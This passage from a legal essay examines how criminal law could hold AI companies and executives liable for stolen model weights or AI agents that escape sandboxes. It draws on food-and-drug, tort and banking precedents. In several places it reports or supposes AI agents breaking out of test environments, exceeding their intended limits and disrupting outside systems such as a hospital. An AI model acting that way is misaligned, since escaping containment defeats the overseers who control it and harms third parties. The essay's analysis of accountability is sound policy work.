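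The judge held that when several people have a duty to act and all fail, each commits a separate crime, so none of the four could use the others' failure as a defence. He acquitted a former partner who had ordered the removal of the building's doors and windows, because the man had left the clinic, had no duty to guard the machine and did not know it was there.

The judge sentenced each of the four to three years' detention, the maximum, but replaced it with community service and a ban on practising their professions for the same period. He also fined them. In a separate civil case, an appeal court in 2005 ordered two of the doctors to pay R$100,000 each, about $40,000 at the time. It ordered the nuclear commission and the state of Goiás to pay the same amount, and upheld an identical award against the former partner whom the criminal court had acquitted. Evangelista reports that further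 appeals were pending in 2013. In a suit brought by the two scavengers, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) also held the federal and state governments jointly liable for failing to inspect the equipment, according to STJ's *Césio 137* (2017).

Homicide is a harm offence, so the doctors' guilt depended on what strangers did. By 12 September 1987 they had been negligent for 21 months, but no court could have convicted them of killing anyone. Two weeks later they were responsible for the worst radiological accident in Brazil's history, though their conduct had not changed. An endangerment offence would have applied from the day they locked up and left.

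### When a thief's choice breaks the chain

Unlike the scavengers, who had no idea what they were taking, the spies in Case A know exactly what they want. This matters because criminal courts usually treat a person's free, deliberate and informed act as breaking the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and a later harm. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, because the victim had chosen to inject himself. If a foreign service used stolen weights to shut down a power grid, the chief executive's lawyer could make the same argument more strongly, because the chief executive never meant to hand over the weights.

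Judges are more willing to hold a careless person responsible for someone else's wrongdoing when that wrongdoing is what he should have prevented. A nightwatchman who sleeps through a burglary, for example, cannot escape blame because the burglar chose to steal. The American Law Institute's influential summary of civil liability adopts this rule, but English courts apply it more sparingly. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a company left a minibus unattended with the key in the ignition, and a thief drove it away and killed a cyclist. The company was not liable. But in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders damaged a yacht after slipping away from officers who had gone to bed, and the House of Lords held that the government could be liable.

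The Home Office had custody of the boys, but the bus company had no control over the thief. On this reasoning, a developer whose agents wreck a hospital's systems is like the Home Office, while one whose weights were stolen by a spy is closer to the bus company. A harm offence is therefore better suited to escapes than to thefts.

A statute can make it easier to convict a defendant when a stranger's interference led to the harm. In the *Empress Car Company* case (1998), an unknown person opened the unlocked tap on a firm's diesel tank, and the diesel ran into a river. The Lords upheld the firm's conviction for causing pollution. Lord Hoffmann distinguished interference that is an ordinary fact of life from interference that is extraordinary. Attempts by foreign spies to break in are by now an ordinary fact of life for a leading AI company. But *Empress* concerned a strict liability pollution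 offence, and in *Kennedy* the Lords refused to extend its reasoning to manslaughter.

A loss offence mostly avoids the problem, because the theft is itself the forbidden result. The prosecutor has to explain how the thief got in but not what he did afterwards.

### Reasonable security against a state

She also has to show that the company's security was far worse than it should have been, and nobody can expect a company to stop every attack by an intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, gives the industry a scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

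| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Since then, developers have mostly committed publicly to lower levels of security. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said that the new standard was not meant to stop states that targeted the company specifically. No developer has since shown publicly that it could hold off a determined intelligence service. In July 2026, OpenAI could not keep even its own agents out of part of its cloud infrastructure.

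A theft by a leading state therefore proves little about whether the victim was careless. A court could compare the company with its rivals, but they may be just as careless. An American appeal court dealt with that problem in 1932, in a case about tugboats that lost their barges after missing a storm warning because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court held that a whole industry could lag behind what was reasonable. The memo in Case A is more useful than any comparison with rivals because it identifies an available precaution that the company's own expert considered urgent.

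One could also argue that a company should not build a model it cannot guard against states. This argument is consistent, and may even be right for the most dangerous models. But if nobody can reach level 5, it amounts to a ban on those models. A legislature should make that decision openly, rather than leave it to a jury trying one executive for a postponed upgrade.

### Reservoirs, tigers and dogs

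The classic English case on escapes is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts and failed to seal them, so the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. The House of Lords made Rylands pay, although he had not been careless himself. It held that anyone who brings something onto his land that is likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does.

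Later courts narrowed the rule. It now covers only unusual uses of land, excludes injuries to people, and allows a defence when a stranger caused the escape in a way the owner could not have foreseen. It would not compensate the patients in Case B, however appealing it is as an analogy.

The common law was similarly strict about wild animals. A zoo had to pay if its tiger mauled a passer-by, however good the fence was. A dog's owner was strictly liable only if he knew that this particular dog was dangerous, though many American states have since made it easier to sue him. AI agents resemble dogs in that most never do any damage. Since the summer of 2026, however, developers can hardly claim to be surprised when one does. These rules cover who pays for the damage, and they do not support imprisoning an owner who took every precaution.

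One dog owner, Marjorie Knoller, went to prison for murder. She and her husband, Robert Noel, kept two Presa Canarios weighing over 100 pounds each in their San Francisco flat. On 26 January 2001, while Knoller was out with one of them, the dogs attacked and killed a neighbour, Diane Whipple, in the hallway. The Supreme Court of California's *The People v. Marjorie Knoller* records about 30 earlier incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. A vet had warned Knoller in writing that the dogs would be a liability in any household, and she had admitted in a letter that she was not strong enough to handle the bigger one.

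A jury found Knoller guilty of second-degree murder. The judge ordered a new trial on that charge because he believed her claim that she had no idea the dog would kill. A higher court disagreed, holding that awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. In 2007 the Supreme Court of California ruled that the judge's test was too strict and the higher court's too lax. Knoller did not need to think that a death was highly probable, but she had to know that she was endangering life and consciously disregard it. The following year another judge reinstated the murder conviction and sentenced her to 15 years to life.

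None of the 30 incidents was a homicide, but together they were strong evidence of what she knew. A harm offence for AI would treat near misses in much the same way. A chief executive would not be punished for a near miss at the time, but each report that reached him would make it harder to excuse a later escape that caused harm.

Noel's position is closer to a chief executive's, because he was out when the dogs attacked. The trial judge thought he was more to blame than his wife, Knoller, since he knew she could not control the dogs and left her to walk them. Even so, prosecutors charged him only with manslaughter and a lesser offence. The Supreme Court saw nothing improper in this, because it was Knoller who had decided to take an unmuzzled dog through the building. The jury convicted both of involuntary manslaughter, and each received a four-year sentence.

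If a patient died in Case B, the engineer who started the training run would be in Knoller's position, and the chief executive would at most be in Noel's. Noel had seen the dogs lunge at people, and one of the dogs had injured his finger so badly that he needed surgery, while the chief executive knew only that agents sometimes escape. If the hospital only postponed operations and no patient got worse, a harm offence limited to death and injury would not apply to anyone.

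### Punishing the danger itself

Drink-driving is the most familiar endangerment offence. The driver is guilty even if he causes no harm. Many American states also make it a crime, usually a minor one, to recklessly put other people in danger of death or serious injury. Italy's planned offence of failing to adopt AI security measures is of this type too.

In Case A, the chief executive could be guilty as soon as he postponed the upgrade, if the weights were dangerous enough and the delay made a theft appreciably more likely. In Case B, the offence could be complete before any agent had left its sandbox. The prosecutor might show that the company ran agents overnight with nobody watching, knowing that they were skilled at hacking. To convict the chief executive, she would have to connect him to that arrangement, perhaps through a budget in which he refused to pay for a night shift.

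The danger is hard to prove when nothing has gone wrong. In a drink-driving case the court can use a breathalyser reading, but no instrument measures how likely a sandbox is to fail. Experts would disagree, and the defence would point out that the sandbox had worked so far. After a disaster, hindsight biases jurors against the executive, because they know that the agents got out and will tend to think that anybody could have seen it coming. An endangerment trial at least makes them judge the executive's decision on the information he had when he made it.

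Prosecutors would also need a way to find out about poor safeguards before they fail. A theft from a company may eventually come to light, and hospital staff notice when their computers stop, but poor safeguards that have not yet failed are visible mainly to the company's own staff. An endangerment offence would therefore depend on inspectors and whistle-blowers. Without them, the executives most likely to be prosecuted would be those who had already lost control of a system, so luck would matter nearly as much as before.

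Most legal systems compromise by punishing the same carelessness more severely when it does harm. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian gets a longer sentence than one who gets home safely, even if both were equally drunk. An AI law could do the same, with fines or a ban from the industry for creating the danger, prison for recklessly losing control, and longer terms if people died. Catastrophes are too rare for the threat of punishing them to deter much by itself, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the two lesser offences.

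### Four hard cases

An engineer with permission to use the weights might steal a copy when he leaves for a rival. His employer had to trust somebody, and under a loss offence the chief executive would be guilty only if the controls were grossly inadequate. Prosecutors could show this fairly easily if any of 2,000 employees could download the whole model without a colleague's approval. They would find it much harder if the engineer was one of five people with access and had persuaded a second to approve the copy. An endangerment offence would cover the company with the weaker controls even if all 2,000 employees were honest.

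A misunderstanding left Anthropic's tests with its contractor Irregular open to the internet, and the agents exceeded limits that Anthropic had intended but nothing enforced. It is unclear whether those count as limits the developer had set. If the law counted only barriers that exist, it could never recognise an escape at a company that forgot to build one, which would be absurd. The law should therefore count the limits a company intended, as long as there is evidence of them from before the test. Rylands had to pay for his contractors' mistake, and making a developer pay for its contractor's is equally defensible. Criminal guilt should depend on whether an executive ignored signs that nobody was checking the contractor's work.

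Publishing a model's weights on purpose may endanger more people than a theft, because anyone can download them, but it is not a loss. It would be strange to jail an executive for letting a spy copy a model but not one who gave an equally capable model to everybody. A loss offence could avoid this inconsistency by covering only models that the law forbids companies to publish. An endangerment offence would need either an exemption for publication or a clear rule about which models are too dangerous to release. Otherwise, it might deter companies from publishing models that help researchers and do little harm.

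If an agent breaks out and an engineer shuts it down four minutes later, a loss offence should not apply, because the company never lost the system. That gives companies a good reason to invest in alarms and in people who respond to them. But agents work fast, and this one may have crashed a hospital's computers before the engineer stopped it. A harm offence could then still apply, if somebody was sufficiently at fault. Under an endangerment offence, the quick response would help the defence, because it suggests that the safeguards worked.

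### Is "loss of control" too vague?

A criminal law has to tell people in advance what it forbids. American courts can strike down a statute that ordinary people cannot understand, or one so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. An offence based on "loss of control" would need to define the phrase, because AI agents constantly do things that nobody specified. If someone asks an agent to book a table and it also signs them up for the restaurant's newsletter, it has arguably gone beyond its instructions, but nobody would call that a loss of control. Without a definition, prosecutors would decide how far an agent had to exceed its instructions before the offence applied.

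The fault standard is less of a worry. In *R v Misra* (2004), the English Court of Appeal rejected two doctors' argument that gross negligence was too uncertain a basis for a manslaughter conviction. The term "serious risk" would probably survive a similar challenge. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because it required judges to imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate how dangerous that was. The Court did not object to laws under which a jury assesses the risk created by the defendant's actual conduct.

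A drafter could replace "loss of control" with a list of events, which might include copying the weights to a computer the developer does not control, entering someone else's system without permission, and obtaining administrator rights that nobody granted. The drafter could also add a time limit, so that an escape counts only if the company fails to stop it within, say, an hour of its start. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but engineers would know what they had to achieve. The list would also go out of date, so a regulator would need the power to propose additions, and the legislature would have to approve any that could send someone to prison.

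She could instead require companies to file their own limits for each system, and punish serious breaches of those limits. But a company that feared prosecution would file limits so loose that its agents could hardly exceed them, so the law would have to set a minimum standard.

The most precise offence would be failing to obey a regulator's order to fix a fault by a certain date. An executive who received that order could not complain that he did not know what the law required. But the offence would not cover any danger that the regulator had not discovered. In Case A, the warning came from the company's head of security, and the chief executive could have ignored it without breaking any order.

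## Punishing officers for their position: the food and drug cases

For most of these offences, the prosecutor must prove that the executive was personally at fault. American food and drug law has largely removed that requirement since 1943. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a manager can be guilty of a crime because his company broke the law and he had the power to prevent it, even if he took no part and knew nothing. The maximum sentence is a year in prison. Under a similar rule for AI, a chief executive who says nobody told him about the alarms would lose his best defence.

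### A drug wholesaler and a supermarket's rats

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping adulterated and misbranded tablets, including a heart drug. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company. The judge fined him $500 on each of three counts, suspended two of the fines and put him on probation, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of digitalis tablets*.

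An appeal court threw out the conviction because it thought Congress had meant to punish only the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that if only companies could be guilty, dishonest ones might treat fines as a licence fee. It also held that Congress had put the risk of bad drugs on people who could at least find out about the danger, rather than on a public that could not protect itself. A manager might therefore be guilty though "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". The majority declined to say which employees stood in that relation, and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to decide.

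The doctrine is also called the Park doctrine, after John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse, where they found mouse droppings beside bales of Jello, one of which had a hole gnawed in it. The agency wrote to Park again. He consulted the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with it. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents were still getting at the food.

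Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. His lawyer asked the jury what a man with that many shops could do except hire people he trusted. The prosecutor replied that Park's system had failed three times and that only Park could change it. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). The prosecutor must prove that the company violated the Act, that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. The defendant can answer that he was "powerless", since the Act does not require the impossible. He must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did have the power. The Court was willing to assume that a president could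 not control daily conditions in 874 shops, but thought he could still deal with basic hygiene in 16 warehouses. The Philadelphia letter counted against Park because mostly the same people looked after hygiene in both cities, so he had reason to know he could not rely on them.

The justices left it unclear whether an officer who took reasonable care could still be guilty. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented, read the majority as requiring negligence. He agreed with that standard and objected only that the trial judge had not explained it to the jury. But FDA guidelines have said that prosecutors need not prove even negligence. The Senate voted in 1948 to punish only wilful or grossly negligent violations, which would have settled the question, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped the change. Few people had much reason to contest the standard when the penalty was $250.

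### Three months for the egg producers

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 salmonella in eggs sickened an estimated 56,000 Americans, and officials traced the outbreak to the DeCosters' farms. Inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas, and manure piled to the rafters in one building. The company's eggs tested positive for salmonella at about 39 times the national rate. Company employees had falsified safety records and bribed an inspector.

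Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. Prosecutors accepted that they had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated when it sold them. The judge still sentenced each DeCoster to three months in prison and fined him $100,000.

The DeCosters appealed, arguing that the Constitution forbids prison for people who have done nothing wrong themselves. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them two to one in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), but each of the three judges took a different view of the law. Judge Diana Murphy held that the Act did not require knowledge, and that the Constitution allowed this because the sentences were short and a minor conviction does not ruin a reputation. She also found the DeCosters negligent. Hens and barns in Iowa had been testing positive for salmonella since 2006, and the family had already eliminated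 it from its farms in Maine with the help of the same consultants.

Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result because the defendants had been negligent, and would have required negligence in every such case. Judge Arlen Beam would not have sent anyone to prison under this rule without proof of a guilty mind. He pointed out that Dotterweich and Park had only paid fines, and that until July 2010 no regulation had required the company to follow the salmonella rules its critics accused it of neglecting. Two of the three judges had serious doubts about imprisoning an officer who was not at fault. Faegre Baker Daniels' *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way* (2017) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

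Officers who know about the wrongdoing can receive much longer sentences. Stewart Parnell ran the Peanut Corporation of America, whose products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 that killed nine people. His company sent customers false certificates of safety. When staff told him that the test results for one shipment were not ready, he told them to "just ship it". A jury convicted him of fraud, conspiracy and food offences that required an intent to defraud or mislead, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to 28 years, compared with three months for each of the DeCosters. He was imprisoned for deception rather than for the outbreak itself, though his case is sometimes cited as proof that food executives go to prison for outbreaks.

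### How often prosecutors use the doctrine

Prosecutors used the doctrine extensively in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Will We See More Strict Liability Prosecutions?* (2009). They have since used it much less against executives of drug and medical device makers. *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (2022), a review in a medical journal, found only 13 prosecutions since 2000, involving six companies. Eleven executives pleaded guilty and juries convicted the other two. The review left out food cases such as the DeCosters', and it could not count cases in which prosecutors only threatened to use the doctrine.

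In ten of the 13 cases, prosecutors alleged that the executive was personally involved, though the doctrine did not require them to. The law firm Skadden (2018) found a similar pattern over the preceding decade. It also found that several officers had first faced more serious charges of deliberate wrongdoing and were convicted only of the lesser offense after a plea bargain or partial acquittal. In practice, the doctrine mostly helps prosecutors who believe an executive knew but can't prove it, or would rather not have to.

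The three exceptions were executives of Purdue, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. Employees had told doctors that the drug was less addictive than other opioids, and in 2007 the company pleaded guilty to a felony. The three executives pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and the prosecution agreed that they had not known about the false claims. Each received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine. They also agreed to pay $34.5 million between them.

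The health department then barred them from federal health programmes for 20 years, which it later reduced to 12. A paper critical of the doctrine argues that, at their ages, this amounted to a lifetime ban from the industry. The Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, published the paper to encourage debate. In 2012 an appeal court held that the department could exclude people based on such convictions, but sent the case back because the department had not properly explained the length of the ban.

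Four executives of Synthes, a medical device company, went to prison on sentences of between five and nine months. The company had tested a bone cement on patients with spinal fractures without permission, and at least two of them died. The judge emphasised that the executives had known the trial was illegal and dangerous and had continued it.

It is hard to tell whether the doctrine makes companies safer. The review argues that the threat deters executives poorly, if at all, because drug companies have broken the law so often. Of the 16 largest settlements in its comparison, only Purdue's led to a conviction under the doctrine. But 13 prosecutions in about two decades are weak evidence of what regular enforcement would do. *No Walk in the Park* (Wasserstein and Ellison, 2022), a reply by two food and drug lawyers, opposed the review's call for more prosecutions. There is some evidence that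 companies at least notice the threat. *FDA Prosecution under the Park Doctrine*, a guide from the insurer Medmarc for its customers, recommends appointing a compliance officer or committee to reduce the risk of prosecution. Such appointments may make factories cleaner or may only add paperwork.

### Guilt without fault

Supporters of the doctrine argue that executives choose to run drug companies and are well paid for it, so they accept the risk of conviction. Executives also control the budget, the staff and the inspections, while patients can't test their own tablets. If prosecutors always had to prove what an executive knew, executives would have good reason to avoid learning about problems.

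Justice Frank Murphy dissented in *Dotterweich*. He wrote that guilt is personal and that a court should not lightly attribute it to someone who had no evil intention and did not know of any wrong. In his view, the company could sue Dotterweich for mismanagement, but that did not make him a criminal. *The Crime of Doing Nothing*, an essay from another law firm, WilmerHale, describes the crime as "being in the wrong position at the wrong time".

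The defence of powerlessness may not protect blameless officers. The Federalist Society paper points out that a company president can nearly always dismiss an employee before the employee does wrong, so a prosecutor can nearly always say that the president had the power to prevent it. By that reasoning, a restaurant owner whose chef secretly waters down the soup could have prevented it by hiring a different chef. This objection is strong against the strict reading of *Park* but much weaker against Gruender's reading, under which the prosecutor must also show that a careful president would have acted differently.

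A negligence rule would also cover most executives who avoid bad news. The strict rule convicts two more groups: executives whose carelessness nobody can prove, and executives who were not careless. Its supporters have to believe that the first group is large enough to justify convicting the second.

Courts find this easier to accept when the penalty is small. A $50 fine for a dirty warehouse carries little public condemnation, and an innocent man fined by mistake loses only $50. Prison would take away his liberty, and a serious conviction may follow him for life. American appeal courts have therefore considered the maximum sentence and the damage to the defendant's reputation. The Eighth Circuit accepts a maximum sentence of one year. In 1985, another appeal court decided that a felony conviction with a two-year maximum was too severe, in a case against a man who had sold a necklace made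 of hawk and owl talons.

These limits are a problem for anyone who wants the doctrine to deter the head of an AI company. In the earlier example, a chief executive would gain $20 million by skipping a safeguard that made a near miss 20 percentage points less likely. With a one-in-five chance of conviction after a near miss, he would install the safeguard only if he would pay at least $500 million to avoid the sentence. If prosecutors no longer had to prove fault and the chance of conviction rose to four in five, that figure would fall to $125 million. A $250 fine is far too small to deter him, though a few months in prison might be unpleasant enough for a very rich man.

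Since prosecutors have seldom charged executives who were not personally involved, however, the chance of conviction might hardly rise.

Exclusion from the industry may be the more useful penalty. A founder who thinks he is building the most important technology in history could fear a long ban more than three months in prison. A ban would also keep a careless manager away from the next system. The court in the Purdue case saw little constitutional difficulty with exclusion, since the government may refuse to do business with people who failed to prevent a fraud against it. That reasoning would cover a ban on selling AI to the government, but a ban on running any AI company goes much further and would need a better basis than a conviction without fault.

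### Treating the AI as an employee

Two legal writers would make it easier to convict the company instead of punishing the executive. Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, starts from the rule that a company is guilty of crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. He would extend the rule to software. As Slabe describes the proposal, if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct would count as the company's own.

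American courts apply the rule for human employees broadly. In 1972 an appeal court upheld the conviction of the Hilton hotel company after a purchasing agent in Oregon threatened to stop buying from a supplier, though his superiors had told him not to. If courts treated AI agents the same way, a developer could not escape liability merely by showing that it had told them to stay in the sandbox. The developer could argue that the break-in did not benefit it, but a company that tests how well its agents hack wants them to succeed at hacking.

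The proposal has more difficulty establishing a guilty mind. Diamantis would infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. One afternoon of harmful conduct would be weak evidence, but if a delivery firm's software sends vans through red lights every day for a month and nobody changes it, a court might fairly conclude that the firm intended, or at least accepted, the result.

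Slabe doubts that prosecutors could easily prove such a pattern, and cites METR's account of how complex and expensive these systems are to investigate. He also objects that the proposal ignores how careful the company was. The company would be guilty because of what its agents did, as it is with employees, however good its safeguards were. Prosecutors would also still have to fit the conduct of software to crimes that legislators defined with people in mind.

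### Failing to prevent the harm

Slabe would instead create a new crime, based on a British model. Large companies have long been hard to convict under English law. *Collective Knowledge and the Limits of the Expanded Identification Doctrine* explains that a company was traditionally guilty only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind and will" had the guilty mind. The leading case also involved a supermarket. In 1969 a Tesco shop ran out of washing powder at an advertised price and charged a customer more, because the manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords acquitted Tesco because it had a proper system of supervision and the manager of one shop among hundreds did not count as the company. Under American food and drug law, a prosecutor could have charged Park in much the same position if the product had been food.

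In 2023 Parliament made it easier to convict a company by treating the acts of its senior managers as the company's own. It had already created offences of failing to prevent bribery and, later, tax evasion. The newest offence of this kind, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, covers fraud. If an employee or agent of a large organisation commits fraud intending to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. It has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities.

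Under Slabe's version for AI, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Using a system inside the company would count as deploying it, so a test like OpenAI's would be covered. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the system or any person knew or intended anything. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm or materially helping others to cause it.

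He would put the burden of proof on the company because it holds the evidence. After an escape, a prosecutor may spend months learning how the sandbox worked, whereas the company can produce the design documents, the alarm records and the engineer who was on call. The trial would examine the safeguards in public. Besides fining the company, a judge could then order it to withdraw the model, for example, or put it on probation while it built a proper safety programme.

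American law already does something close to this by making it a federal crime to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in a case based on such a failure.

There have been few cases under the British offences, and Slabe concedes that such crimes rarely lead to convictions. One of the few contested trials involved Skansen, a refurbishing company with about 30 employees whose managing director had paid bribes to win contracts. The company reported the bribes itself and argued that a firm of its size needed only simple controls. A jury convicted it in 2018, but by then it had stopped trading and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment. The case shows that juries will judge a company's precautions, but also that a conviction means little to a company with no business or assets left.

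Reversing the burden of proof would be more troubling if individuals could go to prison. A company that can't prove its safeguards were reasonable pays a fine, but an executive in that position might spend years in prison because the log files were incomplete. The British offences that Slabe copies do not make managers criminally liable for failing to prevent the wrong. That avoids the unfairness, but a chief executive whose board cannot discipline him would have little to fear from the new offence.

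### Applying the rules to Case A and Case B

In Case A, the chief executive postpones a security upgrade despite a written warning, and a foreign intelligence service copies the weights. If the law required the protection he postponed and made officers answerable for violations, a prosecutor could easily convict him, because he controlled the budget and can't claim to have been powerless. The prosecutor wouldn't strictly need the written warning. But Medmarc notes that failure to heed earlier warnings is one of the factors the FDA weighs when it recommends prosecutions, and an AI regulator would probably care about it just as much.

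If the law forbade the theft itself, however, he could plead powerlessness, on the ground that such thieves would have got in anyway.

Diamantis's proposal would add nothing in Case A, because human spies took the weights and the AI did nothing. Slabe's offence might apply later, if somebody used the stolen model to do enough damage. The company would have developed the model and used it internally, and the memo would make its precautions very hard to defend. But the prosecutor would have to trace the damage to the stolen copy, perhaps years afterwards. The company would also argue that the thief, not the company, had deployed that copy. If Slabe wants his offence to cover theft, the statute should include it explicitly.

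In Case B, where agents leave a training run and disrupt a hospital, Diamantis would treat the break-in as the company's own act. The prosecutor would look for a pattern, such as earlier runs in which agents attacked other networks and nobody changed the training. Under Slabe's offence, the prosecutor would only have to show that the harm exceeded the threshold, and the company would have to defend its sandbox and its response to alarms. If the threshold were set at deaths or hundreds of millions of dollars, a day of postponed operations would not reach it.

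The chief executive in Case B had not heard of any alarm, and he could be convicted only under the officer doctrine. On the strict reading of *Park*, he would be guilty if the company had broken a rule on containing agents, because he could have ordered better containment. Under Gruender's reading, what he should have known also matters. Park had received a letter about rats in his own Philadelphia warehouse before inspectors found them in Baltimore. The chief executive had only read about break-ins by other companies' agents, which is more like hearing that a rival's warehouse has rats. A careful executive would still have had his own company's containment checked. If he hadn't, a jury could reasonably find him negligent, though the case would be much stronger if his company's agents had escaped before.

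### What an AI version would need

Nobody at Park's trial disputed that the food in Baltimore was adulterated, so the argument was about whether Park should answer for it. The argument could be that narrow because food law defines the underlying violation. The definition even covers food held in insanitary conditions where it "may have become contaminated", so an inspector who finds rodent droppings along the walls does not have to find contamination in the food itself.

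AI law has no settled violation comparable to keeping food in an insanitary warehouse. If Congress simply made officers responsible for "inadequate control" of AI systems, a jury would have to decide what the company had done wrong as well as who was responsible. The closest provision in force is in California's SB 53, under which companies can be fined for breaking their own published safety frameworks. A legislature could extend that liability to officers, but doing so would give companies even more reason to keep their commitments vague.

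A better foundation would be a short list of duties that an inspector could check. For example, the law might require companies to have two people approve any copying of the weights, to block every route from a test environment to the internet, and to keep someone on duty with the authority to stop a run. The law should penalise a missing safeguard rather than the escape itself. The DeCosters had cleared salmonella from their farms in Maine, so a judge could say they should have known what to do in Iowa. AI engineers know how to lock down a package store, but they can't yet promise that a capable agent won't find some other way out. If every escape were a violation, courts would have to either accept the defence of powerlessness very often or convict people for failing to solve an open research problem.

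The list would depend on inspectors, as an endangerment offence would. FDA inspectors gathered the evidence in Park's case over 12 days in Baltimore, and the agency notified him by letter before anyone charged him.

Food law also protects a dealer who buys goods in good faith with a signed guarantee from the supplier. Many companies run agents on models they did not build and can't inspect. Without a similar protection, the head of a small accounting firm could be criminally liable for a flaw in a model he rents from OpenAI.

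Congress could also model an AI statute on environmental law. The Clean Water Act, too, covers responsible corporate officers, as Mondaq's *Introduction* to the doctrine notes, but its crimes require negligence or knowledge. A similar AI statute would let prosecutors pursue senior people who took no direct part in the offense, but not those who had been careful.

It would still have to identify the responsible officer. The Supreme Court refused to define the term in 1943, which caused little trouble in a small drug wholesaler. At a large AI company, the chief executive, the head of security and the head of research could each say that one of the others had authority over the sandbox. Legislators could avoid that dispute by requiring companies to assign each duty to a named person in advance, as British banking rules do.

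## Naming the responsible manager in advance: the banking rules

British banks must tell their regulators in advance which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. If a bank then breaks the rules, the regulators know whom to question. If that manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach, they can impose a fine or a ban from the industry. These rules, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, have applied to banks since March 2016 and were later extended to most other financial firms.

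### Why Britain started naming its bankers

Taxpayers rescued several British banks in the crisis of 2008, but regulators punished hardly any of the people who had run them. At HBOS, one of the largest, they fined the head of corporate lending, Peter Cummings, £500,000 and banned him. They never penalised either of the chief executives he had worked for.

In 2013 a parliamentary commission blamed an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility", according to Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* (2022). Committees had approved the big decisions, so each banker could say that everybody was responsible. Assigning each responsibility to a named person in advance prevents this.

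### How the regime works

The bank writes a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager. Regulators prescribe some of these responsibilities, such as protecting the bank against financial crime, and somebody must hold each prescribed one. A map of the whole bank shows how the statements fit together, so gaps are visible.

A regulator must then approve the manager before he starts. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks mainly at how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) at whether banks and insurers are financially sound. Either can turn down someone it considers unfit for the job. Firms must certify every year that more junior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their roles. Basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone at the firm.

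To punish a senior manager for a breach by his bank, the regulator must prove that the bank broke a rule, that he was responsible for the relevant activity at the time, and that he did not take the steps a person in his position could reasonably be expected to take. This standard is close to negligence, so a manager who was careful has a defence even if the breach was serious. If he contests the case, a tribunal decides on the balance of probabilities. Parliament originally planned to make the manager prove that he had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped that plan before the regime began.

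Senior managers also have their own conduct rules. They must delegate to suitable people and oversee them, and they must tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear. Norton Rose Fulbright explains that another rule requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. The head of technology at TSB was found to have broken this rule.

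### The failed migration at TSB

In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts off a computer system it rented from its former owner, Lloyds, and onto a new one run by a sister company. The new system failed, and many customers could not access their money. The failure affected 5.2 million people, and some waited more than six months for normal service, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and in December 2022 the regulators fined it £48.65 million.

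Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, was responsible for TSB's relationship with the sister company. In April 2023 the Bank of England, which includes the PRA, announced that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the outsourcing properly. The PRA also found that he should not have assured the board in the way he did, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early.

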